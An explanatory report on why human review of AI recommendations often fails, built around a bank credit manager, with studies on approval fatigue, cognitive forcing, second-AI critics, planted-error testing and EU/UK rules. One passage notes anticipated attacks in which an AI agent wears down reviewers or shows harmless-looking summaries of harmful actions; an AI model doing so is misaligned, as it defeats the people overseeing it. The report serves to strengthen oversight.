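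Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and the exact thresholds mean little. But the model gives a bank reason not to rely on its reviewers' average detection rate. A team could average 30% because half its reviewers catch 60% of errors and the other half approve everything.

### Approval fatigue

An AI agent may ask for permission several times before it finishes a task. If an agent asks a manager to approve 20 actions for each loan file, such as opening a database or emailing the applicant, the manager will get 800 requests for 40 files. Answering them at 30 seconds each would take almost seven hours, not counting the time needed to read the agent's recommendations.

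People who review an agent's requests tend to develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). They are usually trying to get their own work done with the agent while supervising it, and each request interrupts that work. To judge a request properly, they have to remember the agent's plan, what it has done so far and what could go wrong next. Experienced software developers take shortcuts instead, treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

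According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that users get used to confirmation prompts and start approving actions without checking them. Microsoft argued in its own response that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Google DeepMind has also anticipated attacks that wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

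Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities it requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. A loan officer who only approves finished credit analyses gets no practice writing them, and a new recruit may never learn how.

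Poor review might then make the AI worse. Companies use people's approvals to evaluate and train their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward smooth summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and these will make the next reviewer even less careful. A bank that retrains its credit model on managers' approvals would run the same risk, because it would record each application approved unread as a correct decision.

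Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment, and their evidence is uneven. Research on loss of attention among people who supervise automated systems goes back decades, but for AI agents they rely partly on users' own accounts and on early findings, such as reduced brain connectivity among people writing essays with a language model, which are weak evidence about credit analysis. The training loop is a prediction. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that people evaluate the results of a search but must give an agent authority to act. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show how much skill people lose or how quickly.

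### Explanations that reviewers would rather not read

Paying people for good outcomes can also make them avoid inconvenient information. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. An AI had rated one borrower low risk and another high risk. Participants could choose whether to see its prediction and whether to see an explanation. Some received a fixed 50-cent bonus, while others received $1 if the borrower repaid, according to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*.

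Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that, in an earlier version of the paper, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Participants whose pay depended on loan repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction. They were also about 9 or 10 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation when they knew it might concern race and gender. Most of that gap disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details, so these participants were not just saving time.

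When explanations showed that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to override its recommendation, according to Altiorem. But the recommendation was the profitable choice, so participants paid on repayment had a reason to avoid the explanation, because reading it meant either giving up some expected money or knowingly profiting from discrimination. When other participants could reduce a decision-maker's earnings, they imposed penalties 51% higher on people who had chosen not to see the explanation.

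The participants came from an online panel, with very small sums at stake. Professionals have more to gain from a bonus, but they must also consider their careers and perhaps a regulator. The effect could therefore be larger or smaller in a bank. Still, a bonus tied only to repayment gives a loan officer no reason to look for unfair refusals and some reason to avoid finding them.

In Chan's second experiment, participants undervalued an explanation for reasons that had nothing to do with fairness. An AI had rated a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if the employment gap had caused the rating, they now knew to give the rating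 less weight. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% only after someone had explained the logic to them.

The credit manager could easily do the same. Once the manager learns that the manufacturer's large customer has signed a long contract, it matters much more whether dependence on that customer drove the refusal. But the manager may feel they already know enough and skip the explanation.

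### Who takes the blame

A bank may also unintentionally make it risky for a manager to disagree with the AI. A manager who approves a bad loan that the AI recommended can blame the system, but one who wrongly overrules the AI has nobody else to blame.

As before, q is the chance, in the manager's mind, that the recommendation is wrong. Let A be the personal cost of following a wrong recommendation and R the cost of rejecting a right one. A manager who cares only about blame will override the AI when qA is greater than (1 − q)R, or

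q > R / (A + R)

If wrongly overruling the AI hurts a manager four times as much as wrongly following it, the manager will overrule it only when at least 80% sure that it is wrong. A manager who has read the file carefully and is 70% sure the AI is wrong will still sign off on its recommendation. The bank gets nothing from the good review it paid for, and its records look the same as if nobody had read the file.

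Employees must also often justify and defend AI decisions they don't fully understand, according to a field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology described in Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026). They rarely pass on the AI's output unchanged. A customer who is refused a loan may therefore hear the loan officer's justification of the AI's rationale, and may reasonably assume that the officer made the decision.

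What a firm calls its AI could matter too. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes an experiment in which managers had 20 minutes to review five documents containing errors. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had written the documents, others that an AI team member called Alex-3 had, and the rest that a human colleague called Alex had. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles, one of the researchers, compares naming an AI to calling a spreadsheet Steve, after which people might start to feel that Steve made the mistake. The label made no significant difference across the whole group. It mattered only among managers whose organisations already had AI "employees", so the experiment is weak evidence that a name alone shifts blame.

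### Cigna's claim denials

In many US states, an insurer can't refuse a claim on medical grounds until a company doctor has reviewed it. In March 2023, ProPublica reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, handled some of these reviews. A system called PXDX compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it. Doctors then signed off the mismatches in batches.

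Company records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors didn't open patients' records, and one former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." Cigna had estimated that only about 5% of people would appeal, so it could expect few patients to challenge a wrong refusal.

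Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says PXDX is simple sorting software that matches codes, does not use AI, and speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also says the check happens after treatment, so it does not prevent anyone from getting care. Patients sued in California in 2023, arguing that they had not received the individual review they were entitled to. In March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue.

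The published figures don't show how many refusals were wrong, and most may have been right if the matching rules were accurate. But a doctor can't find out in 1.2 seconds whether a patient had an unusual reason for a test, so the signatures added almost nothing to the software's accuracy. Even a simple system can turn a doctor's review into a formality if the doctor receives only a list of refusals to sign.

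### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

The Australian government hired Deloitte Australia for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The employment department published the report in July 2025. Deloitte's staff should have confirmed before delivery that the report's sources existed and supported its claims, and the department had a chance to check them before publication.

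Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found about 20 errors. As the Associated Press reported that October, they included an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to academic works that don't exist. Rudge noticed the problem when he saw a book attributed to a colleague who hadn't written it. Anyone could have caught the error by looking up the title, but it took someone who knew the colleague's work to suspect it.

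Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. A corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a language model, GPT-4o, in part of the work. Deloitte did not say whether the model had produced the errors, and the public record doesn't show who, if anyone, checked the references.

The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed, but Rudge did not think the recommendations could still be trusted. The corrected version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to Rudge that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. The new footnotes can show that evidence for a claim exists, but not that Deloitte relied on it to reach its conclusions.

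## Which designs help reviewers catch errors?

A manager with plenty of time and a fair bonus can still miss errors if the AI's answer appears too early or the evidence is hard to reach. Researchers have tested several ways to improve reviews, mostly outside lending. A good design raises the detection rate, d, without raising the false override rate, f, too much.

In the loan example, how suspicious managers should be depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong on 4% of approvals, each percentage point added to d saves the bank $8 a file (0.04 × 0.01 × $20,000), while each point added to f costs it $38.40 (0.96 × 0.01 × $4,000). To break even, a design that makes managers more suspicious has to add almost five points to d for every point it adds to f. For start-ups, where the AI is wrong 20% of the time, each point added to d saves $40 a file and each point added to f costs $32.

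### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Having the manager decide before seeing the AI's recommendation is a form of cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and enforced pauses make doctors think before they settle on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) introduced cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

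Some people saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately. In some cases, they also saw the AI's confidence when it was low. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the advice.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
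| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing raised d from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI did far better on the same meals. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the forcing designs must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% in those cases. If managers reacted the same way, the bank would gain 19 points of d and lose 5 points of f. That would cost about $40 a file on loans with a 4% error rate but save $600 a file on start-ups.

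The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a 30-second pause. People also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who most liked and trusted the system did worst when it was wrong.

Judging first failed in a more recent test with medical professionals. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture on the screen also didn't match the sound.

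Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half the physicians had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer. In the last block, they got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so they were changing correct answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly.

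The trial had 24 people in each group and ten recordings in each block, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The AI also failed more suddenly than most real systems would. But the trial is good evidence that judging first doesn't protect people who believe the AI is better at the task than they are. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study in which three forcing designs did not reduce an AI's influence on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

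The physicians' first answers could still have exposed the fault if somebody had been tracking how often they agreed with the AI. Suppose managers working alone are right on 80% of yes-or-no decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they will agree with it on 74% of files (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If its accuracy drops to 50%, agreement drops to 50% too. A bank could see that change within a hundred files or so, even if no manager notices anything. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases, are better placed than a busy doctor to spot a malfunction.

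A full decision on every file is costly, but it may keep managers in practice, which the trial did not test.

### Evidence that reviewers can check

The AI can show the manager where its claims come from. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

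| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Showing sources alone improved both rates, which few designs do. When people saw an explanation with the sources, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither. Given the bank's costs, sources alone would be better only if the AI were wrong on more than about 13% of approvals. Below that rate, the explanation would save more money by preventing mistaken overrides.

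Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and some said the links alone made an answer credible. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, but they also spent about twice as long on each question (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1). Because participants chose whether to open sources, those who did may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway.

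The sources in the experiment were mostly accurate and relevant, but a bank can't assume that its AI's sources will be. The bank could link each claim to a line in the borrower's accounts and have software confirm that the line exists and contains the stated figure. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation so that people see them before the explanation satisfies them.

People also caught more errors when an explanation contradicted itself. They accepted 69.7% of wrong answers in those cases, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. The researchers hadn't planned these contradictions, which appeared in only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong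 answers, so differences between the questions may account for some of the effect. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so software that highlighted contradictions would have caused no false alarms in this small set, but it would have missed 9 of the 12 errors.

### Splitting the advice into parts

A bank could show managers separate AI verdicts on a borrower's accounts and its sector, so that they can see where the two conflict. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this idea on 240 people, who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, its specifications, and both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications.

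The partial verdicts made people agree with the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. People accepted 74.7% of right advice instead of 69.8%, and overrode 35.8% of wrong advice instead of 41.9%. Written reasons also raised acceptance of right advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%, but didn't help people correct wrong advice.

The harm came from cases where the two partial verdicts matched. Seeing them agree cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%, while seeing them disagree had almost no effect. People took agreement as proof that the AI was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether the verdicts matched or not. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so one could easily repeat the other's mistake.

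In a real system, disagreement between the partial verdicts might be a useful warning. The bank can check by comparing error rates on closed files. If approvals go wrong 2% of the time when the verdicts match and 10% when they conflict, the screen could show the conflict and the 10% figure, and nothing extra when they match. The researchers recommend something similar but did not test it in their experiment.

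Splitting a case by requirement may work better than splitting it by type of data. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked cases against the requirements for a default judgment, a court ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a claim. The AI did better than unassisted people on every requirement, but people who had its help caught most of its mistakes and did better than the AI alone on most requirements. This may be because each requirement is a narrow question with a definite answer, unlike the question of whether a car looks fairly priced.

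### How the AI presents its advice

An AI can argue both sides. In Palod's experiment with exam problems, this raised the detection rate slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a more radical version, Evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each outcome but recommends nothing. The manufacturer's file would come with a case for lending and a case for refusing. This prevents the manager from copying the answer, but it withholds a recommendation that is usually right. The design suits loans that the manager can judge at least as well as the AI.

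Plain statements of uncertainty have a mixed record. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between advice with a confidence figure and advice without one. Kim and colleagues note that in earlier experiments only some ways of expressing uncertainty helped people rely on language models appropriately. The bank's AI could be more specific than "80% confident". It could report that the file does not show how long the main customer is committed, so the manager would know what to look for. It could also give a past error rate on similar loans, such as 4%, which the manager could compare with the break-even rate.

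The AI could also prompt the manager for a view before showing its own recommendation. This is a conversational version of judging first, with the added risk that the AI's recommendation will repeat the manager's view. The bank can avoid that by having the system store its recommendation before the manager types anything. No experiment described here tested this arrangement with a chatbot. According to *AI Watchdog*, researchers have also not yet tested cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulative chatbots over a long conversation.

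Finally, the AI could point out a decision that needs care without recommending anything. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this on about 300 chess players, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games the AI revealed the best move at critical moments, and in others it only warned that the moment was critical. Revealing the move helped more at that moment, but players then made more mistakes on later moves they had to work out themselves. Warnings improved both the immediate decision and later play. They gave expert players over 70% of the immediate benefit of seeing the move, but helped weaker players less.

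The chess AI was extremely accurate, so the experiment tested how well people think after receiving help, not whether they catch an AI's errors. A warning system also doesn't protect people when it fails to warn them. Still, telling an experienced credit manager to "check the customer contract" may help nearly as much as saying "refuse", without giving them an answer to copy.

### A second AI as critic

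A second AI can check every file for a few cents, and it doesn't get bored. Its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If the two AIs are wrong on shares a and b of files, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors of pairs of open models judging the same claims. Suppose the bank's AI recommends 1,000 approvals, 40 of them bad, and a second, equally accurate AI reviews the same files. With that correlation, both would be wrong on about 11 files, compared with about 2 if their errors were unrelated. They would disagree on about 58 files, half of them bad loans and half good ones.

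The bank could send only those 58 files to the careful manager, who catches 60% of bad loans and wrongly overturns 3% of good ones. This would save about $339,000, compared with $315,000 if the manager reviewed all 1,000. The manager would catch fewer bad loans but would no longer turn away good borrowers whose files were undisputed. If the correlation were 0.6, however, the saving would fall to about $181,000. These estimates also assume that the manager does equally well on the disputed files, which are probably harder.

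A larger panel doesn't remove the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, such as whether one contradicts the other. With an average correlation φ between the errors of k judges, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main set of questions, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The panel did no better than its best member. People disagree on many of the questions, so the models might share fewer errors on clearer material. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between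 language models and a different kind of AI judge.

Critics are more useful when they look for faults than when they vote, because a manager can act on an objection that only one of them raises. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of eleven AI systems caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors.

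Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the stronger of the other models found about as many errors as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap, less capable model did no better than the original model.

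All seven errors that Litvak's systems missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure. The manufacturer's file has the same kind of problem, a missing contract. A bank shouldn't expect a critic to notice missing documents unless the critic has a list of what the file must contain.

Critics also raise false alarms. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on the ten papers, but nobody checked how many of the comments that weren't about the planted errors were right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They judged 92.3% of the best human reviewer's criticisms correct. Three AI reviewers scored 6 to 10 points lower, but their correct criticisms were more significant. A manager who receives fifty objections per file will soon stop reading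 them if one in six is wrong.

### Time, knowledge and authority

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises four conditions for meaningful oversight of medical AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. A bank can provide all four, but some more easily than others.

Giving reviewers enough time mostly means asking them for fewer approvals. Suppose a proper review takes half an hour and the manager has ten hours a week for reviews. Twenty careful reviews of loans with a 4% error rate save the bank about $6,300. If the manager instead rushes through forty loans at 15 minutes each and mostly defers to the AI, the bank loses about $940.

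Training alone may not give managers enough knowledge to catch AI errors. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Researchers then gave half of them flawed advice on three of six cases. Those physicians averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only accurate advice. One flawed answer cited a test result that wasn't in the file. Because every physician took the course, the trial can't show how much it helped, but it didn't fully protect them from flawed advice.

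Giving reviewers the authority to overrule an AI does little good if using it puts them at risk. Research reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) suggests that doctors who disagree with an AI are at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit.

The bank can set a threshold for overrides from its own losses and earnings, rather than leave managers to weigh the blame. A bad loan loses $20,000 and a good one earns $4,000, so lending pays only when the chance of default is below one in six, or about 17%. A manager who puts the chance at 30% should therefore overrule an approval, even though the loan would probably be repaid. Because most such overrides will look like mistakes afterwards, the bank has to judge them by the reasons the manager recorded at the time. Otherwise, managers would learn to stop making them.

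The manager also needs information that doesn't come from the system under review. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. Some outperformed the algorithm that advised them. Adding details from case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, helped the researchers predict these judges' decisions but not the weaker judges' decisions. The better judges apparently knew which extra facts mattered. Weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Calling the manufacturer's customer is useful because it provides relevant information from outside the system, but a site visit would make the manager's decision worse if it led them to put too much weight on a smart reception area.

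### Planted errors

None of these arrangements shows whether the bank's managers catch errors. The bank can find out by slipping files with known errors into the queue and counting how many the managers catch. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) recommends this test to any executive who relies on human review.

For years, airports have used software that adds images of fictional threats to the X-rays of real bags, because real bombs are so rare that screeners could go a whole career without seeing one. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, these images are meant to make threats less rare, give screeners feedback and measure their performance. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that detection is lower when 2% of images contain a target than when 50% do. False alarms are also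 less common when targets are rare, so planting errors for reviewers to find could raise the false-alarm rate f along with the detection rate d.

Planting errors also lowers the bonus needed to make careful reading worthwhile. With an AI that is wrong 0.5% of the time, the bank needed to offer about $667 for each right decision. If it plants errors in 2% of files, about 2.5% of files contain errors, and the bonus falls to $2 / (0.025 × 0.6), or about $133.

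That is still too expensive, because careful reading prevents only $60 of losses a file. The bank would do better paying only for results on planted files. Suppose it also plants an equal number of sound files, pays $175 for each planted error caught and deducts $175 for each planted sound file turned down. Careful reading then earns the manager $2 a file on average, which covers the effort. Signing or rejecting every file earns nothing. Since managers can't tell which files are planted, they have to read them all.

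The scheme fails if managers can tell which files were planted. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy to find that the AI systems caught nearly all of them, and only subtler changes, including deletions, separated good reviewers from bad. The bank should copy errors from its own past loans and leave documents out of some files. It should also remove the planted files before any money moves and keep them out of the AI's training data.

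Measuring the detection rate, d, takes months. Ten managers who each review 20 files a week would together see about 17 planted errors a month. After three months, the bank could estimate the team's rate to within about 13 percentage points. Estimates for individual managers would be much less precise, so the bank shouldn't rank them on a few months' results.

Some errors never reach a manager because the AI decides the file alone or the second AI raises no objection. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) therefore proposes planting flaws across everything AI agents do and reporting the share that gets past both AI monitors and people. The bank could do the same by planting errors in renewals as well as in the files it sends for review.

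### A specification for reviewing loan decisions

1. The AI decides renewals above the tested cut-off, and auditors check a random sample. Managers decide new loans to established firms and start-ups. They also reconsider a refusal if the applicant appeals or if its main reason depends on a document missing from the file.
2. Before anyone reads a file, software checks it against a list of required documents, including contracts with major customers, and staff request whatever is missing.
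3. The AI stores its recommendation before the manager opens the file, and it never sees the manager's notes.
4. Each manager reviews at most 20 files a week, with half an hour for each. The manager records a decision, the main reason for it and the estimated chance of default.
5. The screen then shows the recommendation, links to the relevant lines of the accounts, the AI's past error rate on this type of loan and the most serious objection from another company's AI. The written explanation opens last.
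6. The manager makes the final decision and lends only if the chance of default is below 17%. Nobody may penalise an override that the recorded reasons support.
7. A separate team plants errors in 2% of reviewed files and adds the same number of sound closed files. It also plants some errors among renewals.

The team's manager should see the figures below each month. The examples are invented. On loans with a 4% error rate, review loses money if d falls below about 21% or f rises above about 11%. The first two limits are each set either at that point or early enough for the bank to act before reaching it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording the severity of each defect and how long it took to find, and the last row includes both.

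| Monthly figure | Example | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, last three months | 31 of 52 (60%) | Below 45% |
| Sound planted files wrongly turned down, last three months | 2 of 52 (4%) | 6 or more |
| Planted errors a manager caught at first, then accepted after seeing the AI's view | 4 of 52 | More than the number missed from the start |
| Agreement between managers' first decisions and the AI | 74% | A fall of 5 points from the previous quarter |
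| AI errors found in audits of renewals | 2 of 500 | 8 or more |
| Planted errors in renewals that nobody caught | 3 of 10 | Any that could have caused a very large loss |
| Reviews finished in under ten minutes | 3% | Above 10% |
| Second AI's objections that managers upheld | 24 of 50 | Below one in five |
| Refusals reversed on appeal | 6 of 30 | Several with the same cause |
| Time from a mistake to its discovery, by severity | 5 months for serious ones | Any serious mistake that a customer found first |

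## When does the law require a person to decide or a reason to be given?

The bank planned its reviews around its own losses, but the law can require it to involve a person or give a reason even when that costs more than it saves. The requirements depend on where the applicant is and whether the applicant is an individual or a company. Several of these rules changed during 2026, so a firm should have a lawyer confirm the current text before relying on any date.

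### Decisions that nobody really made

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people and are based "solely" on automated processing. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 allows such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

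Because the rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company might try to avoid it by having a person sign off. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the lender would have to explain the decision, and it would not have the information SCHUFA had.

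If the credit manager's bank buys its recommendations from a vendor and its managers follow nearly all of them, the vendor may be making an automated decision about every consumer who applies, even though a manager signs each one. The court set no threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A 91% agreement rate would be relevant evidence, but managers might also agree that often because they had checked the files and found the system right. It is less clear how far the judgment applies when a bank runs its own system, where the main question is whether the manager contributed anything to the decision.

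The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22, in November 2025. Parliament was still considering them in August 2026, as Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act*.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan. These provisions took effect in February 2026.

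The same Act relaxed the rules on automated decisions. A British lender no longer needs one of Article 22's three grounds unless the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health or religion. But it must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. This resembles the cheapest option in the bank's earlier calculation, in which a person reconsiders only the refusals that applicants contest.

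The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, although ministers can make regulations about it. Cigna's reviews, which averaged 1.2 seconds, would be hard to call meaningful. The credit manager who reads three paragraphs and signs is a more difficult case, because the manager has the authority to overrule the AI but has looked at nothing that would justify overruling it.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

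The EU AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants, assess individuals' creditworthiness, or set prices for life and health insurance. The high-risk list does not include business loans, most insurance claims or investment decisions. The GDPR also protects only people, so a company like the manufacturer has little protection under either law. However, separate EU banking rules let business borrowers ask a bank to explain their credit rating.

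According to Kowalski, under the Commission's draft guidelines a firm can't change a system's high-risk classification by adding a human reviewer, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The Act does exempt systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, so most consumer credit scoring and résumé ranking systems don't qualify.

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the firm that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the article requires that a person be able to override the system, but not that one be present for every decision.

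Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that deployers must keep logs for at least six months and inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. The credit manager's case supports them, because the bank, not its vendor, decides how many files the manager gets and what happens if the manager wrongly overrules the AI. Awareness may also achieve little, since flawed advice appeared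 to mislead the physicians in Lahore even after their course on AI.

### Which EU duties apply now

EU legislators postponed the oversight duties in July 2026, a few days before the duties were due to start. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The postponement covers AI used in employment and credit assessment, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause.

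| EU rule | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions based solely on automated processing | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Helping staff to understand AI | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI; marking AI-generated content | Applies since 2 August 2026; providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark content |
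| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and consumer credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explaining individual decisions | Not postponed by name, but may have little effect before 2 December 2027 |

If a decision relied on a listed high-risk AI system and significantly affects someone, Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives that person a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. The deployer has to provide the explanation, but only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes.

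The Omnibus postponed only three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the remaining provisions apply from 2 August 2026 unless legislators postponed them. But the article that classifies systems as high-risk was postponed, so Article 86 depends on a category that has no legal effect yet. Applicants may therefore gain little from the Article 86 right until December 2027. A cautious lender can prepare its explanations now, particularly since the GDPR already requires some of them.

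The exemption for existing systems may matter more than the dates. If a high-risk system is on the market before the new deadline, the Act applies to its provider and users only once its design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, but private firms have no final date. A bank that installs a consumer credit system in autumn 2027 could avoid the oversight duties for as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The exemption may not last long in practice, because vendors update language models often, but it gives firms a reason to keep an old system when a better one is available.

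According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, if anything determines whether a human fallback is real until late 2027, it will be contracts. A bank's contract could require the vendor to store recommendations before managers see a file, or to allow planted errors.

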